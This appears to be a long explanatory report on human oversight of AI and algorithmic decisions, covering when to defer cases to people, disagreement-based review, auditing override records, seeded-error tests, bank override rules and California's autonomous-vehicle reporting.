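The update gives some support to dividing the work. Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task ($p = 0.031$). The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a division set in advance, too few to show an effect. The new finding is tentative because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

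### Deciding who judges each case

An organisation can also divide whole cases between people and AI. In learning to defer, a program uses past decisions to learn which cases the AI should answer and which it should pass to a person. Let $a(x)$ be the AI's chance of being right about case $x$, $h(x)$ the person's chance, and $c$ the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units as accuracy. The program should pass on the case when

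$$h(x)-a(x)>c.$$

If the person is 85% likely to be right, the AI is 70% likely to be right, and the person's time is worth five percentage points of accuracy, the person should take the case, but the AI should keep it if the AI is instead 95% likely to be right.

People differ in which cases they handle well, so the program may also have to choose who handles each one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this with images distorted by random noise and three simulated experts whose answers come from real people's labels. Each expert was right about 44% of the time on average. The program learned to send images to more suitable experts, which made its answers more accurate than those from a rule that picked an expert at random whenever the AI was unsure.

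A person's accuracy can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises the usual assumption that accuracy stays fixed, and models people as improving with practice, then declining as they tire. That seems realistic for long review sessions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused a much smaller share of the dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

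The best evidence on how to divide cases comes from two studies led by the economist Nikhil Agarwal. In one, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study treated the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the correct answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. The clinical history did improve it, which shows that the radiologists had useful information the AI lacked.

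The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combined the two sources of evidence:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,E_{\text{AI}}+d\,E_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $p$ is the radiologist's final probability of disease, and each $E$ measures the strength of the evidence on a logarithmic scale. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have $b=d=1$ and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The estimates were $b=0.26$ and $d=0.88$, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. If an AI prediction was independent evidence and should have multiplied the odds of disease by four, radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.4.

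The AI's prediction wasn't independent evidence, because it was based on the same X-ray the radiologist was reading. Radiologists failed to allow for this overlap, which sometimes moved their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Telling them to trust the AI more would therefore have corrected their tendency to give it too little weight, but not their failure to account for the overlap. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point, that the value of AI help depends on both its accuracy and how much its information overlaps with the person's.

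Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should judge each X-ray for airspace opacity, a sign of possible lung disease. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should judge almost every X-ray, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should judge about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI in this study dates from 2019, so a hospital using a newer system would need to recalculate these shares.

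In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and earned more for correct answers. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true, adjusted so that statements rated 80%, for example, were true about 80% of the time. The researchers used a first experiment to learn when people beat the AI, then compared five policies in a second:

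| Who decided | What people saw of the AI's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People | Exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Nothing | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Exact probability | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3% of the time. People added the most when the AI gave a probability of 50%, where they were right 62% of the time. When it gave 81%, they were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed it. In the best policy, the AI decided cases where its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates for those remaining cases added almost nothing.

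The case for keeping people involved weakens as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. They did not repeat the experiment with this model.

Dividing cases by confidence also has a serious weakness, because nobody can override the cases that the AI decides alone. When the AI is confident but wrong, the cases where review is most needed will go unreviewed. In Allegheny County, for instance, automating the confident scores would have stopped call workers from correcting the faulty ones among them.

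### Asking a second person only after a disagreement

An organisation can keep a person on every case without showing that person the AI's answer. Julian Berger and colleagues test such a procedure in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI assess the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person assesses the case without AI advice and breaks the tie.

In a yes-or-no decision, the final answer differs from the AI's only when both people independently reach the opposite answer. An override therefore needs a second person's approval, but the second person gives an independent judgement instead of checking the first person's. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The two people will catch $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the AI's errors and wrongly override $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of its correct answers.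 Overall accuracy is

$$0.8\times(1-0.09)+0.2\times0.49=82.6\%.$$

The person and the AI would disagree in 38% of cases, so the second person would have to judge only those. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the same procedure is right only 86.8% of the time, so the organisation would be more accurate using the AI alone.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, not in live use. The datasets contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, the researchers applied the procedure to every possible pair of people who had answered without AI help, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

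| Task | Gain over AI advice | 95% interval | Needed a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 2022 study | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 2024 study | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| True and false headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
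| Positive and negative book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Positive and negative beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The procedure did better in all ten datasets, although the intervals for four of the gains include zero. The paper's pooled gain is about 4.5 points, but 62% of the cases come from the rearrest dataset, and the simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. The procedure also used 1.2 to 1.5 people per case instead of one, so some of its advantage may come from the second opinion rather than from hiding the AI's answer.

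It was more accurate mainly because people who see an AI's advice are reluctant to change their minds. When they disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was correct. When they disagreed with wrong advice, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. People probably often misjudge the same cases that an AI does.

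The procedure therefore lowered both the false-override rate and the catch rate. Compared with people who saw the AI's advice, the procedure was right 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so per 1,000 cases the procedure would avoid about 80 false overrides and miss about 27 more errors. If a missed error is more than about three times as bad as a false override, ordinary AI advice would do less harm.

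That calculation may be too pessimistic for medicine, where the harm depends mostly on whether the doctor misses a disease or raises a false alarm. A doctor can miss a disease by following a wrong AI or by rejecting a correct one. The procedure had a higher true-positive rate in all ten datasets, which for skin cancer means finding more cancers. It could therefore suit cancer screening even though it catches fewer of the AI's errors.

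Explaining the AI's advice usually didn't close the gap. The procedure was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses were in the hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, so a second person was little better than chance. The procedure works best when people are competent and their errors differ from the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the same advantage in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, where groups that combined people and AI systems did better than either alone because they made different errors.

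### Reserving overrides for people with a proven record

Some bail judges did better than their algorithm and most did worse, although both groups overrode it at similar rates. People whose past overrides have been good are hard to identify, which complicates the natural policy of giving override rights only to them.

Measuring one person's skill takes many cases. To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, an organisation needs to see how the person handled about 92 wrong outputs. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that requires roughly 1,850 reviewed cases with known answers. The bail study had only about 610 cases per judge, too few to grade judges individually.

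A small test will also make some reviewers look like experts by chance. Suppose 100 equally skilled reviewers each have a 60% chance of catching any given error, and each takes a test with 20 errors. About five of them will catch at least 16, which looks like a catch rate of 80% or more. An organisation that gave those five override rights would be rewarding luck, and would find this out only by testing them again on new cases.

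The policy could also be unfair to staff. Someone who gets the hardest cases will look worse than an equally skilled colleague with easy ones. People without override rights can't build up a record of good overrides, so an early run of bad luck could exclude them permanently, unless the organisation also records what they would have decided. The policy could be unfair to the people affected by the decisions too. For example, a patient with an unusual condition might get an exception on Monday but not on Tuesday, when a different doctor is on duty. An organisation using a high-risk system in the EU would also need to make sure that someone with the power to override was overseeing it.

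Over the longer term, workers with no power to disagree could lose skill, because they would have less reason to learn to judge cases themselves, as Allegheny's call workers had done before the risk score arrived. One alternative is to vary the help people receive instead of their authority. AlphaGalileo's press release *AI Recommendations* describes a program by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that decides when to show a recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, depending on the person and the AI's confidence. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version designed for accuracy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. The researchers also built a version to support learning, but the press release gives no results on how much people learned.

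In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues found that tailoring the division of cases to people's measured ability or effort would barely improve accuracy. They also cite evidence that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts which radiologists benefit from AI. Radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy benefit more, so testing how well they judge it might be a better guide than seniority.

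A good track record may be more useful for choosing the second person in the disagreement procedure. In five of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, the least accurate third of people gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie, but did about one point worse when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. The 17-point gain is probably too high, because the researchers ranked people on the same answers they used to calculate the gains. But this arrangement needs the best reviewers for only a minority of cases, and everyone else still has to form a judgement and can challenge the AI.

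## How to audit an override record

An organisation needs to estimate its own reviewers' catch rates and false-override rates to tell which override policy suits it or which reviewers are best. Few override records contain enough information for this.

### What to record

A useful record has an entry for every output, including the ones people accept. Each entry should contain the following:

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
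|---|---|
| The output and the system's version | A new version may have a different error rate |
| What the reviewer saw | The underlying data may change after the decision |
| Any judgement made before seeing the output | It shows whether the system changed the reviewer's mind |
| The decision, and what replaced a rejected output | The replacement may be wrong too |
| Time taken | A few seconds is too short to read a long file |
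| The stated reason | It can point to a fault, although many stated reasons are unreliable |
| The later outcome | It may show who was right |

The second item requires a stored copy of the screen or the data behind it. Without one, auditors face the same problem as the researchers in Allegheny County, where some records had changed since the call. The record should also keep earlier versions of anything the reviewer typed, since the reviewer can get a different score by changing an answer instead of overriding.

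Recording who reviewed each case and how the organisation assigned it also helps an auditor account for some reviewers getting harder cases than others.

Someone also has to read the record. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three groups of overseers. The first corrects single outputs as they appear, the second watches for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and the third enforces laws and contracts. The record is most useful to the second group, because a radiologist who corrects one report can't see that colleagues have corrected the same mistake forty times that month.

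### An audit of 10,000 decisions

Suppose a record contains 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are overrides and 9,500 are acceptances. Experts review a random sample of 100 from each group. They find that 70 of the overrides were right and that two of the acceptances were wrong. Scaling up gives these estimates for the whole record:

| | System wrong | System right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 350 | 150 | 500 |
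| Accepted | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 540 | 9,460 | 10,000 |

The estimated catch rate is 350/540, or about 65%, and the estimated false-override rate is 150/9,460, or 1.6%.

In the audit, 70 of 100 overrides were right, which gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 78% for the share of good overrides. The reviewers therefore almost certainly corrected more errors than they introduced. If every justified override led to the right answer, about 340 of the final decisions were wrong, compared with 540 if the reviewers had always followed the system.

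The sample provides much weaker evidence about how many errors the reviewers missed. Two wrong acceptances in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 7%. Across 9,500 acceptances, that means about 50 to 665 missed errors, and a catch rate between about 35% and 87%. The range for the catch rate is slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the 350 caught errors as exact.

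Checking more overrides would hardly narrow the estimate of the catch rate. Even if the experts reviewed all 500 and found that exactly 350 were right, the catch rate could still be from 35% to 87%. If they instead reviewed 1,000 acceptances and found 20 wrong, the range would shrink to about 55% to 74%. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on acceptances, although overrides are easier to find and usually look more interesting.

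A clean sample can also be misleading. If 3% of acceptances were wrong, the full record would contain 285 missed errors, but experts checking a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

Auditors looking for faults to repair can find errors faster by concentrating on suspicious acceptances, such as those where the reviewer's first answer differed from the system's. To estimate the catch rate, they also need a random sample of the other acceptances, and must weight each group by its size. If 8,550 acceptances show no warning sign, an error rate of 1% among them means about 86 more missed errors.

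### Auditors who favour the machine's answer

The system can influence auditors just as it influences the people they are auditing. Suppose the auditors see the system's answers and mistakenly side with it in 20% of the cases where it was wrong. They will count 56 of the 100 sampled overrides as right instead of 70. In a large enough sample of acceptances, they will find an error rate of 1.6% instead of 2%.

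The estimated catch rate hardly changes, because the estimates of caught and missed errors both fall by a fifth. But the false-override rate appears to rise from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the system's error rate appears to fall from 5.4% to 4.3%. The organisation might overestimate the system's accuracy and conclude that its reviewers are too suspicious of it.

The error is worse if auditors are especially reluctant to disagree when the system and the original reviewer agreed. If they miss half of the wrong acceptances, the estimated catch rate rises to about 75%, when the true rate is 65%.

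Auditors should judge each case before they see the system's output or the reviewer's decision. At least two auditors should assess some of the same cases, to show how much the verdicts depend on the auditor. As with the reviews of drug alerts, agreement between auditors wouldn't prove them right.

### Planting known errors

Reviewing ordinary acceptances is slow when few of them are wrong. An organisation can speed this up with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them.

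Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in a similar way. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes a system that adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of real passengers' bags. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag. The system records every fake threat that the screener finds or misses.

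These screeners search for weapons and have no AI recommendation to overrule. But a bank could use the same method by showing a loan officer a deliberately wrong score. The bank would need to withdraw the score before anyone acted on it, just as Anthropic made sure the dangerous commands in its experiment never ran.

Small samples also make catch rates imprecise. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

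Buser and colleagues examined how many tests an airport needs, using almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. They divided each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the scores in one half matched those in the other. If a test has reliability $r$, a test $k$ times as long should have reliability

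$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to about 0.82. This formula matched the airport's data well.

About 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when the average screener caught less than 90% of them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 fake threats, depending on the half-year. The number rose as screeners' scores improved, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't be used to distinguish good screeners from excellent ones.

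Other workplaces may need a different number, depending on how much their staff vary. A reviewer who sees 50 outputs a day, one of them a seeded error, would need 32 to 65 working weeks to see the 159 to 324 seeded errors suggested by the airport's figures. An organisation can measure a whole team much sooner. If 20 reviewers each see 20 seeded errors and together catch 240 of the 400, the interval for the team's catch rate is roughly 55% to 65%, provided the errors are varied and the reviewers don't differ too much.

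### Why seeded errors can be too easy

The airport's fake-image results were useful for ranking screeners but overstated how many real weapons they would find. Buser and colleagues compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught on the fake images.

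Poorly made fakes explain only a little of this gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners examined 600 of the images an airport had used, mixed with harmless ones. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to its surroundings, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

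The choice of bag mattered much more. The system often projected weapons onto a few loose items in a tray, whereas a terrorist would probably hide one in a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about ten percentage points. An organisation that plants errors in AI outputs should therefore focus more on placing them in hard enough cases than on making them look polished. Errors the AI has made are a good source, because invented ones tend to reflect what the inventor finds obvious.

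People are more likely to miss something they seldom see, and real bombs are extremely rare in baggage. Adding fake threats helps keep screeners alert, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the fakes continue. If an organisation plants errors for a month and then stops, its reviewers may catch fewer real errors afterwards than they did during the test.

Reviewers may also learn to expect only fake cases. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has never seen a real weapon may assume a suspicious bag is safe once the system indicates that the threat isn't one of its fake images. This is one reason they recommend continuing covert tests.

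People can also learn the test. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, but each library showed only about 250 different items, from four angles. A typical screener saw roughly 690 fake threats a year, more than the number of different items in the two libraries combined. Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the images each year, which may have been too few. The researchers suggest replacing the easiest images first when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

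Seeded errors also don't measure the false-override rate. The airport's system counted the real bags that screeners rejected, but screeners rejected many of them for incorrectly packed liquids or laptops, so the researchers couldn't treat the rejections as false alarms. An organisation that uses seeded errors still needs experts to review a sample of ordinary overrides.

### Outcomes that never arrive

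Banks can audit some of their overrides without experts by waiting to see which borrowers repay. US bank examiners call it a low-side override when a lender approves someone who fell short of the required credit score or another fixed criterion. A high-side override is when the lender refuses someone who met every criterion.

Only low-side overrides, in which staff approve applicants the model would refuse, produce a repayment record. A bank that studies defaults can therefore learn whether its staff were too generous but not whether they were too strict. Comparing strict and lenient staff who handle similar applicants can help, as it has in studies of bail judges. If the bank is willing to accept the losses, it could also lend small amounts to a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse.

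Even when the outcome is known, it can be misleading if the override changed it. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that a social worker's visit may itself reduce the risk to a child. If a call worker overrides a low risk score and the resulting visit helps the family, the good outcome can make the override look unnecessary.

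Examiners can audit overrides without data on outcomes by checking whether a bank treats similar applicants alike. *Fair Lending*, a handbook from the OCC, a US bank regulator, explains the procedure. Suppose a bank requires a score of 620 but approves a white applicant with 605 because of many years with one employer. Examiners look for Black applicants whom the bank refused even though they scored 605 or more and had been with one employer just as long. For high-side overrides, in which the bank refuses someone who met the required score, examiners look for white applicants whom the bank approved despite the same weakness that led it to refuse a Black applicant.

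Before comparing individual files, examiners can use statistics to check whether overrides are equally common among similar applicants from different groups. They also ask who may override, what guidance staff have and how the bank documents each decision. Warning signs include "excessive overrides", a long list of criteria with no indication of which matter most, and frequent use of "other" as a reason. This procedure is good at detecting unequal treatment, but a bank that made the same bad overrides for everyone could still pass.

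Checking whether overrides turn out well is a separate task, and US regulators now give banks less specific advice about it. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told bank managers to review how overrides performed. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that guidance in April, along with broader guidance from 2011. The fair-lending handbook is not on the list of withdrawn documents. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but its sections on validation and monitoring don't mention overrides. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

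### When the override rate becomes a target

The OCC's handbook doesn't define "excessive", which may have encouraged people to guess. In an undated question on the trade site BankersOnline, someone asks whether examiners investigate lenders that override more than 10% of credit scores. The person who replied said that people in the industry believe so, but that the written procedures contain no such limit. The 10% limit is only a rumour, but it shows how an override rate can affect behaviour without being an official target.

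Suppose a lender believes in the 10% limit and has already overridden 99 of its last 1,000 scores. A loan officer then finds strong evidence that two applicants' scores are wrong. The lender can refuse one of them a justified override or avoid recording one, perhaps by correcting the application until the score changes. Either way, its override rate stays within the limit but becomes a worse guide to what its staff are doing.

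A minimum rate would be no better. Targets for speed can also distort what people do, and Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If managers respond by setting a minimum review time, people can leave the file open while they do something else.

Catch rates on seeded errors are harder to manipulate, but it can still be done. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on fake threats. This gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like, and they can also raise their scores by rejecting more bags, including harmless ones. An organisation can reduce these problems by using audit results mainly to improve the system and train staff, and by requiring much stronger evidence before it disciplines anyone.

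### California's disengagement reports

California collected a public override record for years before deciding it wasn't very useful. Companies testing self-driving cars had to report each year how far the cars drove and how often someone switched off the self-driving mode. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a "disengagement" meant that the technology had failed or that safety required a person to take control.

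A low number of disengagements per mile could mean that the car was good, that its roads were easy or that its test driver was slow to react. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each car makes ten dangerous errors. One company's drivers take over 12 times and catch eight of the errors, while the other company's drivers take over 60 times and catch all ten. The second company has five times as many disengagements, although its car is equally safe and its drivers prevented more danger. If the state or the public judges companies by their number of disengagements, both companies have a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over.

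California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ended the reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide "meaningful safety insights". Companies also didn't have to file them for cars under deployment permits, so the record left out commercial services.

Under the new rules, companies must report the following:

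- **System failures.** These count when a test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the car from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car has stopped in a traffic lane and can't continue unless someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking during tests.** The car must slow by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
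- **Crashes and total miles travelled.**

Most of these duties also apply to cars in commercial service. Some of the new provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Hard braking is a better measure for comparing companies because it depends on what the car did, not on how cautious its test driver was. It still needs interpretation, since braking hard for a child is the right thing to do. The rule on system failures leaves more room for judgement. If a driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist, but no part has obviously broken, the company has to decide whether the takeover counts. It might, because the definition includes degraded performance. Companies had asked for this measure instead of disengagements,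 partly to avoid reporting routine events.

The DMV was right to stop publishing a total that combined precautionary takeovers with those caused by failures, but the precautionary ones can still be useful to the company. Engineers can replay each one in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover. A bank or court can't easily get even this much evidence about an outcome that an override prevented.

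### Using overrides to train the next model

An override record can supply training labels for the next version of a system, but some of those labels may be wrong. In the worked audit, treating every override as correct would give the new model 350 good corrections and 150 bad ones, and treating every acceptance as correct would add 190 wrong labels. For a yes-or-no decision, 340 of the 10,000 labels would then be wrong, fewer than the old system's 540 errors. A model trained on these labels could therefore be better than the old one.

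Whether it is better depends on the kind of mistakes reviewers made. If the 150 bad overrides are scattered at random, a model trained on enough data may largely ignore them. But if reviewers repeatedly reject the same kind of sound output, the model will learn to reject it too. For example, a model trained on the less skilled bail judges' overrides could copy their overreaction to out-of-state addresses and apply it to every defendant.

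Training a model only on later outcomes avoids copying people's decisions, but it can teach the model to predict the wrong thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child protection model that predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home. Some children are in danger even though their families need help rather than separation. Call workers may recognise these cases, but a model trained only on removals will tend to score them too low. The outcome is also missing for any type of call that workers always screen out, and the usual statistical corrections don't work unless workers let some of those calls through.

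De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they are consistent and from outcomes everywhere else. Usually only one expert has judged each case, so the researchers have to infer whether others would have agreed:

1. They train a model to predict what an expert would decide.
2. They select the cases where this model is very confident.
3. They estimate how much each expert's past decisions influenced each of those predictions. A prediction that depends on only one or two people doesn't count as consistent.
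4. In the cases that pass, they use the experts' decision as the correct answer. In all others they use the observed outcome.
5. They train the final model on this mixture.

In tests on child-abuse hotline data, the method made the model significantly more precise for high-risk cases that the removal outcome had missed. Organisations can therefore use it to draw on expert knowledge without copying every decision. But De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief or prejudice, and that this can't be ruled out from the data alone. They suggest checking whether the consistent decisions differ between demographic groups, which can reveal a possible problem but can't settle whether one exists.

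Suppose three experts are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent. In a yes-or-no decision, they will all agree in 52% of cases, and about 1.5% of their unanimous answers will be wrong. If a shared false belief also makes all three wrong in one case out of ten, and the other nine are as before, they will agree slightly more often, but about 19% of their unanimous answers will be wrong.

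Override records are also weak evidence of expert agreement, because every reviewer has seen the system's answer. If the system repeats a mistake and most reviewers accept it, the record will show experienced professionals agreeing on the wrong answer. Judgements that people recorded before seeing the output are much safer to train on. Those judgements can still share a bias, so experts should check a sample before training begins. The organisation should also keep some of the checked cases out of the training data to test whether the new model is better than the old one.
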